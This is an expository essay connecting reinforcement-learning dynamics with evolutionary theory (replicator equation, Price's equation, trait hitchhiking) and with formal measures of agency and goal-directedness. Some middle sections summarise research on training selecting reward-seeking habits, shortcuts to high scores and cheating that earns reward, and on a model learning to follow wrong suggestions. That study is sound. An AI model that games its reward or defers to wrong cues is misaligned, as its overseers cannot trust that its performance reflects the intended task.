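In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In one widely used method, GRPO, the model answers the same question several times and training compares the answers' rewards. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25, so training makes the two correct answers more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, the answers have no effect on training, just as selection has no effect in a population whose members are all equally fit.

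For a very simple policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, the resemblance to selection can be exact. Suppose each action *i* has its own adjustable number θᵢ, called a logit, and its probability is

πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

Let *r*ᵢ be the reward for action *i*, and *r̄* the mean reward, Σⱼ πⱼ*r*ⱼ. Whatever makes the logits change, the probabilities change at the rate

dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ (dθᵢ/dt − Σⱼ πⱼ dθⱼ/dt)

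An action therefore becomes more likely if its logit is rising faster than the average.

The ordinary policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to the slope of the mean reward with respect to that logit. Raising θᵢ by a small amount ε raises πᵢ by επᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and lowers every other πⱼ by επᵢπⱼ. Adding up the effects on reward gives a slope of πᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*). Because of the factor πᵢ, the logit of a rare action moves slowly even if the action earns a high reward.

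The natural gradient corrects for this by measuring the size of a step by how far it changes the probabilities instead of the logits. It multiplies the slopes by the inverse of a matrix *F*, which has πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) on its diagonal and −πᵢπⱼ elsewhere. The list of slopes is equal to *F* times the list of rewards, so undoing *F* leaves the rewards themselves. Each logit then rises at the rate *r*ᵢ, give or take a constant that is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the probabilities. Putting *r*ᵢ into the equation for dπᵢ/dt gives

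dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for asexual types that spread when their fitness is above average. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) includes this derivation and describes the ordinary gradient as a "warped" version of the same process. With the ordinary gradient, the rate is

dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ [πᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) − Σⱼ πⱼ²(*r*ⱼ − *r̄*)]

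Suppose the first of two actions has probability 0.1 and reward 1, and the second has probability 0.9 and reward 0. The mean reward is 0.1. The natural gradient raises the first action's probability at a rate of 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. The ordinary gradient raises it at a rate of 0.1 × (0.09 + 0.072) = 0.0162.

A larger step size could make up that difference, but the difference would still vary with how rare the action is. If the first action's probability is 0.01, it grows at a rate of 0.0099 under the natural gradient and about 0.0002 under the ordinary one. Relative to the current probability, that is slightly faster than before under the natural gradient and about eight times slower under the ordinary one. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines this "rich-get-richer" tendency and how strongly the outcome depends on a model's starting point.

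The ordinary gradient can also favour one of two equally good actions. Suppose A and B both earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, while a third action earns nothing. Under the replicator equation, A stays exactly twice as likely as B. Under the ordinary gradient, A's logit rises at 0.14 and B's at 0.07, so the ratio grows. Reward plays the role of fitness under the replicator equation, but under the ordinary gradient an action's growth also depends on how common it already is.

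The match with evolution also holds for separate steps. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that natural-gradient training of such a policy multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with its advantage over the average, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the factor is 2 for the rewarded action above and 1 for the other, the first action's probability rises from 10% to 0.2 / 1.1, or about 18%. Two types of bacteria that started in the same proportions would change in the same way if the first left twice as many offspring as the second. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses this match to design a training rule for neural networks. According to *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021), an idealized version of PPO, another common training method, also takes the replicator form when its steps are very small.

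### What the equation leaves out

A sampled response has no parents, because the model doesn't copy earlier responses. A later correct answer may resemble an earlier one only because the same weights produced both. The process is close to Charbonneau's thought experiment, in which a researcher records which bacteria survive and synthesizes the next batch to match. Here the policy takes the place of the researcher's records. On Godfrey-Smith's view, types of response can therefore change in frequency as if they were reproducing, although no response is a reproducer.

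The equation also assumes that every action has its own logit, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all its responses. Suppose actions A and B share one logit, *w*, a third action C has a fixed logit of 0, and only A is rewarded. *w* starts at 0, so each action starts with a probability of 1/3. Under the replicator equation, B's probability should fall at a rate of 1/9, because its reward is below the mean. But A can only become more likely if *w* rises, which also makes B more likely. The ordinary gradient raises both probabilities at a rate of 1/81, and the natural gradient would only change the speed. B becomes more likely even though it gets no reward, so its S is very low.

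This is similar to a gene spreading because it lies next to a useful one. Crossing-over can eventually separate the two genes, and training can separate two behaviours if some weight affects them differently. If no weight does, the two behaviours are one behaviour for the purposes of training. The weights therefore limit how finely we can usefully divide behaviours into candidate units. Biologists have less guidance for dividing chromosomes into genes.

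Shared weights are also a source of novelty. A hard problem may require two steps that a model rarely takes. If training on easier problems makes each step common, responses that contain both become likely, just as acacias with both hollow thorns and guard ants become likely once selection has made each trait common. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, studied this in an artificial world of rewriting rules, where they knew exactly what the model had seen before reward training. They conclude that such training can build new strategies from simpler skills, instead of only amplifying skills the model already has.

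In Godfrey-Smith's terms, this is a partial origin explanation, but it doesn't involve descent from parent to offspring. In an evolving population, the next useful mutation arises in a descendant of an organism that had the previous one, whereas a language model can combine two skills it has never used in the same response.

| Score | Successive states | Single weights | Subnetworks | Sampled behaviours |
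|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | No reproduction, though each state resembles the last | No reproduction | No reproduction, though a circuit can persist | No parents, but types of response recur reliably |
| V | Nothing to measure | Nothing to measure | Present, but depends on how one divides the network | High while responses to the same prompt differ |
| α | Nothing to measure | Nothing to measure | Present when circuits reduce the same error | High for the same prompt, because probabilities add up to 1 |
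| C | High: small steps usually change the error slightly | High, for the same reason | Unmeasured | Uneven: one wrong digit can cost the whole reward |
| S | Nothing to measure | Nothing to measure | Probably low: other circuits affect the error | Low where behaviours share weights |

Behaviours are the best of the four candidates, but they have no parents, so they fall well short of a paradigm case. Their uneven continuity (C) matters less than it would in biology, because training adjusts probabilities, and the mean reward changes smoothly with those probabilities even when each answer is either right or wrong.

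### Traits that spread without earning a reward

Some researchers apply evolutionary mathematics directly to trained behaviour. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible responses as a population and ask how the average level of a trait changes in one training step. Let *s* be the amount of the trait in a response and ω the response's new probability divided by its old one. They derive

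change in trait = Cov(ω, *s*) + E(ω × Δ*s*)

This is Price's equation with ω in place of relative fitness. The second term is zero for a trait that anyone can identify from the text alone, because a flattering answer is still flattering whichever version of the model produces it.

A trait can spread even if the reward doesn't depend on it. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct and polite, 10% correct and rude, 20% wrong and polite, and 40% wrong and rude. If training doubles the weight of correct answers, the polite share rises from 50% to about 57%, because correct answers were already more often polite than wrong ones. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and compare it to Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes, which developed floppy ears and spotted coats although he bred them only for tameness.

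In the main experiment, a small language model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and was rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right during training, then tested the model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. If the training suggestions had been right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong one. If they had been right 10% or 25% of the time, suggestions had almost no effect. The model therefore relied on suggestions only where they had been right more often than a random guess among four options, which is right 25% of the time. The change predicted by Price's equation differed from the measured change by less than 0.033.

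They also tracked 15 features of another model's internal activity. Generally, features associated with high rewards at the start became stronger and those associated with low rewards became weaker, before levelling off after three to five steps. For this test they trained only the layers after the one they were measuring. Otherwise a feature's meaning might have changed during training, which would have made the second term of the equation hard to interpret.

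The close fit is weaker evidence for selection than it looks. Price's equation holds for any change in probabilities, whatever caused it, so the fit mainly confirms that the researchers estimated its terms accurately. They describe the equation as a method of accounting that can't forecast a training run. Its "selection" term also includes the effects of shared weights. In the example of A, B and C, the unrewarded action B has an ω above 1, so a trait found only in B would appear to be under positive selection. A simulation in the same paper avoids this problem by giving each of its 8,192 combinations of prompt and action a separate logit. In that simulation, an unrewarded trait rose when it was associated with good actions and fell when it was associated with bad ones, which is clear evidence of hitchhiking.

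Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, ask which training pressures make a trait more common. They describe those pressures quantitatively using a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which they report testing on several training set-ups and models.

One such pressure may be the variety of the training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes a model more likely to start reasoning about how to earn reward, and that with enough variety this habit dominates after training even if it is initially very rare. Counting training steps suggests why. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 steps equally among environments, each with its own shortcut to a high score. Training can reinforce each shortcut for 100 steps if there are ten environments, but for only ten steps if there are 100. A general habit of working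 out what the scorer rewards could be reinforced on all 1,000 steps in either case.

### Selection of cognitive patterns

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) call habits of this kind cognitive patterns, meaning computations inside an AI that influence its actions. They are neither single responses nor clearly defined circuits. One example is a pattern that makes a robot reach for rubbish when it sees some nearby. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to what the AI does. One could measure this by disabling the pattern and seeing how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change. Training selects a pattern if the pattern's influence grows.

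The model predicts which patterns will become influential from how strongly the behaviour they cause leads to their own selection and how likely they were to arise. The second factor matters because reward cannot favour one pattern over another if both always lead to the same rewarded actions. Which of them prevails then depends on other factors, such as what the network learned before training by reward, or which pattern is simpler for it to represent. A pattern may also never get a chance to spread. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current networks finish training without some kinds of cheating that would have earned high rewards, because they never happened to try them.

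Cognitive patterns fit Godfrey-Smith's scheme poorly. A pattern's influence is a quantity that can grow, like a tree's height, rather than a number of offspring. Patterns are also at least as hard to count as genes. The model's definition of a motivation is broad enough to describe any AI as a large collection of motivations, one for each action it takes in each situation. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends the vocabulary anyway and judges it by whether it helps people understand and control language models. That is a conventionalist's standard, but he also suspects that the most useful vocabulary will correspond to how training works, which a realist would welcome.

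The model's proponents acknowledge its limits. If early training steps strongly affect what later steps can do, a single diagram of causes and rewards will predict little. For example, an AI caught cheating early may never discover a subtler way to cheat. Developers also test trained models and change the training if they dislike the results, which adds a second round of selection that may favour different patterns. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that AI systems' own reflection and the ideas they pass to one another might eventually shape their motives more than training does.

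### From learning back to evolution

Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Design for an Individual*, apply the comparison in the other direction, using neural networks to explain how groups of organisms became new individuals. Selection on groups can explain cooperation among the cells of a body once bodies reproduce as wholes, but it cannot explain the first steps, because only the cells were reproducing then. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a process that organizes the parts without relying on selection among wholes.

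A simple form of learning strengthens the connection between two neurons when both are active together. Each change uses only information about those two neurons, yet the whole network can learn to store patterns and find better solutions to problems. Watson and colleagues argue that natural selection has a similar effect on relationships between species. In a model by Daniel Power, the population sizes of the species represent the digits in a Sudoku puzzle, and species compete strongly if their digits together break a rule. Repeated disturbances make the community settle into many different states, most of them poor solutions. As selection on individuals changes how the species affect one another, the community settles into better solutions, even though no community reproduces.

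Watson and colleagues also propose a test for when a whole matters to evolution. It does only if whether a change in one part is beneficial or harmful depends on the other parts. Suppose two cells thrive only if one reproduces and the other maintains the body. Becoming a reproductive cell helps if the partner is a body cell but hurts if the partner is also reproductive. It isn't enough for the parts to do better together, because the same variant may be favoured in every group and only spread at a different speed. This test is stricter than Bourrat's requirement that a whole's properties not be aggregative.

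In computing, the same pattern is called "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network with a single layer of simple neurons cannot compute it, because each input always pushes the output in the same direction, whatever the other input is. Adding a layer between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One neuron in that layer detects "the first but not the second", another detects "the second but not the first", and the output neuron responds to either. Watson and colleagues hypothesize that new individuals similarly require layered interactions among their parts, and that natural selection can build those layers the way training builds a deep network.

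This remains a hypothesis. They acknowledge that their earlier models did not produce a new level of individuality, since the communities did not become reproducing units and their members remained independent. Their proposal also requires the layered interactions to control how the parts reproduce. A trained network can easily compute "exclusive or", but none of its neurons reproduces, so it meets the hypothesis's computational requirement without becoming a Darwinian individual.

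## Whether a unit of selection is also an optimizer

A population with high scores on Godfrey-Smith's criteria can evolve complex adaptations, but its members need not be trying to achieve anything. HIV belongs to a paradigm Darwinian population, and few people would say that a virus has goals. Biologists still often write about genes as if they had aims and strategies. Godfrey-Smith objects to one form of this habit.

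### Evolution as a contest between agents

In the symposium by Dennett and colleagues, Godfrey-Smith objects to the view that evolution is a contest between agents that persist while the bodies carrying them come and go. He does not object to adaptation or to asking which trait would work best. Dennett treats "Cui bono?" ("who benefits?") as the central question in all evolutionary thinking. On Dennett's view, an altruistic act can spread only because some selfish entity, usually a gene, lasts and receives the benefits.

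Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, describe a case without such an entity. Some bacteria make an enzyme that helps their neighbours, but making it lowers their own fitness. Variants A and B, at different places in the genome, each switch production on. Cells with both variants die, which leaves two kinds of helper (Ab and aB) and one kind of non-helper (ab). An experimenter always pairs Ab with aB, and ab with ab. So the help A causes never reaches another carrier of A, and the same is true of B.

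Both variants still spread. Suppose, as in the earlier example of altruists in pairs, that each cell has a baseline of 10 offspring, receiving help adds 5 and giving help subtracts 1. Every helper then has 14 offspring and every non-helper has 10. If each kind of helper starts as a quarter of the population, each rises to about 29% in one generation, and the non-helpers eventually disappear.

Helpers succeed because they receive more help than non-helpers do. Fletcher and Doebeli derive the general condition from a game in which each helper in a group of *N* pays *c* to produce a benefit *b*, which all *N* members share equally. If a helper has *e*₁ other helpers in its group on average, and a non-helper has *e*₂, helping spreads when

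*e*₁ − *e*₂ > *cN*/*b* − 1

With *N* = 4, *b* = 8 and *c* = 3, the right-hand side is 0.5, so a helper's three companions must include, on average, 0.5 more helpers than a non-helper's do. The companions need not carry the same gene.

Even suicidal help can evolve in this way. Suppose each carrier of A or B has a probability *q* of bursting to release the enzyme. A carrier benefits only if it survives and its partner bursts, so its expected payoff is (1 − *q*)*qb*. If *b* is 10 and non-helpers get a payoff of 1, helping spreads when *q* is 0.5 (a payoff of 2.5) but not when *q* is 0.9 (a payoff of 0.9).

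A defender of agents could say that A and B are both selfish beneficiaries, or that they form a partnership. Godfrey-Smith answers that calling them selfish beneficiaries only restates that both variants do well. Calling them partners, he says, adds nothing true to the facts that the two types meet and that each does something useful for the other.

The model refutes the claim that altruism needs a selfish entity that gets back the help it causes. It is less effective against a looser kind of agent talk, in which we ask only whether a variant's carriers do better by helping. Under the experimenter's rule, a cell that lost variant A would be paired with a non-helper and have 10 offspring instead of 14, so this question gets the right answer. Fletcher and Doebeli admit that their example is very artificial.

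### The case for agent talk

Dennett's defence rests on the intentional stance, his term for predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. People take this stance towards animals, computers and each other. He thinks there is no principled line between literal and "as if" uses of it, and that asking for one is the kind of essentialism Godfrey-Smith's graded scheme was meant to avoid. Agent talk is also common throughout biology. Molecular biologists think about strategy when they study the arms race between jumping genes and the genetic elements that combat them. Dennett expected Godfrey-Smith's book to contain cases in which such thinking had misled biologists. He found none, but he did find Godfrey-Smith using it himself in a passage about aligning "reproductive interests".

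Queller, a working biologist, defends agent talk because it helps him generate hypotheses quickly. He asks whether selection would favour a gene that gives a full sibling one extra offspring but leaves a half-sibling with three fewer. A full sibling has a one-in-two chance of sharing a rare gene by descent, and a half-sibling has a one-in-four chance. The gene's net gain is 1/2 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = −1/4, so selection would oppose it. Reaching this answer with a full genetic model would take much longer.

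Queller treats the strategy as a metaphor with known limits. It does not cover drift, and it can fail when biologists don't know how genes produce a trait, although he points out that a full genetic model would then fail too. He also thinks strategic reasoning sometimes works better for genes than for organisms. In the sickle-cell case, he doubts that selection optimizes any property of individual people, but how well each gene variant does follows from how often it is paired with each possible partner.

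Godfrey-Smith replies that the only way to judge a purely practical defence is to compare the method's successes and failures with those of the alternatives. He admits that his book doesn't make this comparison, but Dennett and Queller don't make it either. He grants that some of the phrases Dennett quotes are agential, but says the others are ordinary descriptions of causes.

Much of this dispute disappears once we separate the method of treating genes as agents from the theory that they are agents. Queller's calculation can be quick and correct even if no gene pursues anything, so its success is not evidence that genes are agents. Dennett would answer that having a goal just means being usefully predictable in this way. His answer can be made precise, because usefulness for prediction comes in degrees and can be measured.

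### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG is how much better we can predict a thing's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The goal is expressed as a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome.

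1. For every level of success that is possible, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the thing except how successful it is.
2. Choose whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the thing actually does.
3. Subtract the accuracy of a random guess.

In symbols, if each decision *d* has *n* options and *p*(*d*) is the probability that the best-fitting behaviour gives to the option actually chosen, then

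MEG = E[Σ (ln *p*(*d*) − ln(1/*n*))]

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random has an MEG of 0.

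Doubling the value of the cheese does not change the score, and nothing can score above zero for an outcome it cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such cases a negative score if the direction matters.

An agent's success earns a lower score when its goal is easier to reach. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a grid beside a cliff to reach a goal. When the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to three, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies would have succeeded. When a computer instead searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its route better than the official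 one.

The choice of goals can also make the goal-directedness score meaningless. Anything that behaves predictably gets the maximum score if the goal is defined as doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

### Whether behaviour would change if its effects did

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block it as well as any plug, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

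In their example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right and ends up on the chosen side 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. The experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its choices depend on their consequences, and the method classifies it as an agent that pursues the cheese.

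Whether a candidate counts as an agent under this test depends on where its boundary lies. A thermostat would not adapt if someone turned the heater into a cooler, so by itself it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning and conclude that the training process is an agent but the trained policy usually is not, because it no longer changes.

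These two measures can give different results for a Darwinian individual. Suppose one of Fletcher and Doebeli's Ab bacteria could either make the enzyme or not. With its partner's behaviour fixed, making the enzyme reduces its own offspring from 15 to 14 and raises its partner's by 5. If it always makes the enzyme, it has a MEG of 0.69 for the goal of increasing its partner's offspring and, with the minus sign, −0.69 for increasing its own. But it would keep making the enzyme even if it became poisonous to its partner, so the bacterium fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

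The population would respond, because helpers would poison each other, leave fewer offspring and become rarer. By the reasoning about the thermostat, the bacteria together with the process of selection come closer to being an agent than any single bacterium does. But it is hard to say what their goal would be. If altruists pair at random, selection removes them even though this lowers the average number of offspring, so the population is not simply maximizing its own growth.

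### Measures for language models

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies similar ideas to language models and separates willingness from ability. A model may fail at a task because it cannot do it or because it does not use the abilities it has. The paper therefore tests the model on parts of the task, infers what it could achieve overall, and compares this with what it does achieve. For example, a model that could improve an estimate by taking many measurements, but stops after one, is less goal-directed than its abilities allow.

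*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, which are programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The tests use altered environments and environments with several goals.

| Measure | What it tests | Boundary of the candidate | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | How well a goal predicts behaviour | The researcher chooses which variables are its decisions | The researcher supplies one goal or a set to search |
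| Kenton and colleagues | Whether behaviour adapts when its effects change | The researcher chooses the variables, and whether to include the process that made the candidate | The method finds them, but only among the chosen variables |
| *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* | How fully a model uses its abilities | One language model | The task the researchers set |
| *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* | Behaviour in altered environments, and internal activity | One language model agent | Goals the researchers propose |

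None of these measures requires reproduction, so a single trained network can score highly even though it is not a Darwinian individual. But someone must decide what the candidate is before applying any of them.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goals are just as hard to specify. A mouse that runs to cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in one maze may fit all three. They also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to identify the task from a network's weights. Those programs did no better than chance. This is limited evidence against probes, because probes usually read a network's activity rather than its raw weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that their programs' design may have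 contributed to the failure.

### One robot or the pair

Comparing a single agent with its team tests whether scores at different levels are comparable. Suppose two robots see a heavy token on the left or right and can move it only if both go to it. Each independently goes to the token 80% of the time. When the other robot is treated as part of the environment, each robot has a MEG of 0.19 for moving the token, the same as the mouse. The pair has a MEG of 0.39 because it makes two decisions.

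The pair's score is higher only because there are more decisions to predict. As MacDermott and colleagues note, a larger decision problem offers more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. The maximum score is 0.69 for one robot and 1.39 for two, and each score is 28% of its maximum. But we could also treat the same behaviour as a single choice among four options (both robots go to the token, only the first, only the second, or neither). The best prediction then gives "both" a probability of 0.64 and each other option 0.12, and the pair's score is 0.34, or 24% of the maximum.

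| Robots and goal | Each robot | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a heavy token together, as two decisions | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Moving a heavy token together, as one four-way choice | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Each collecting its own light token, as two decisions | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Ending up on the same side, with their shared signal left out of the model | 0 | 0.69 |
| Ending up on the same side, with the signal included, as two decisions | 0.69 | 1.39 |

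The third row shows that a pair can score high without being a team. These robots do not interact, but the pair scores as high for the total number of tokens as the cooperating pair does for the heavy token. Price's equation had the same problem with the pairs of fast runners, where it counted differences between individuals as selection between groups.

In the last two rows, a radio signal sends both robots left or both right, with equal probability. If the model leaves out the signal, each robot seems to move at random, and only the pair seems to have a goal. If the model includes the signal, each robot can be seen to follow it perfectly and has the maximum score.

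Two recent papers require more than a high score before treating a group as an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) argues that a group is goal-directed only if it would have acted differently in different circumstances, and that much earlier work measures collective behaviour without a criterion for when a collective agent exists. *A Matter of Time* (2026) requires evidence, as well as interaction among the members, that the group maintains the constraints that keep it going, has its own standard of success or failure, and controls its behaviour in a way that goes beyond what its parts do. The robots with light tokens would clearly fail by these standards, whatever their combined score.

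Partners that react to each other are harder to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If one moves away, the other must work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculation soon becomes intractable. The robot example avoids this problem by holding each partner's behaviour fixed, which would be a poor assumption for agents still learning from each other.

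### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make an argument about agency that resembles conventionalism about levels of selection. On their account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its circumstances in pursuit of that goal. They argue that a system meets each of these four conditions only relative to a choice the observer makes, and they call the set of four choices a reference frame.

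The boundary around a person using a stick could include the stick or leave it out. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer considers. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has that goal, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, so the observer needs some principle for excluding trivial goals. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

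The measures largely confirm this dependence. The robots' scores changed with the boundary and with the variables in the model, and the thermostat's status changed when its designers were included. MacDermott and colleagues add that Kenton and colleagues' method can find an agent in one causal model and none in essentially the same model, depending on whether someone has labelled certain variables as mechanisms.

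The measures give less support to Abel and colleagues' further claim that these choices are arbitrary. A goal that values every outcome equally fits any behaviour, but its MEG is always zero. The broken thermostat can have a high MEG for producing its own setting, but it fails Kenton and colleagues' test because it would keep that setting whatever the effects. A model that leaves out the robots' radio signal also misses a real cause of their behaviour. If an experimenter jammed the signal, so that each robot chose a side at random, the robots would end up together only half the time, and the model could not explain why. Including the signal still leaves open whether to score one robot or the pair.

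Abel and colleagues present their argument as philosophical. They leave a formal proof and the question of how to choose a frame to later work, but mention that one could prefer the frame that predicts or explains most. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because a score measures only how well a model fits a system. But how well a specified model fits a specified system is a matter of fact.

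Agency scores also differ from the individual and group descriptions of selection that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith showed to be equivalent, because the robots' individual scores don't determine the pair's score. Two robots that follow a hidden signal each score 0 when the model omits the signal, as do two robots that each toss their own coin to choose a side. But as a pair, the first two score 0.69 for ending up on the same side, while the second two score 0.
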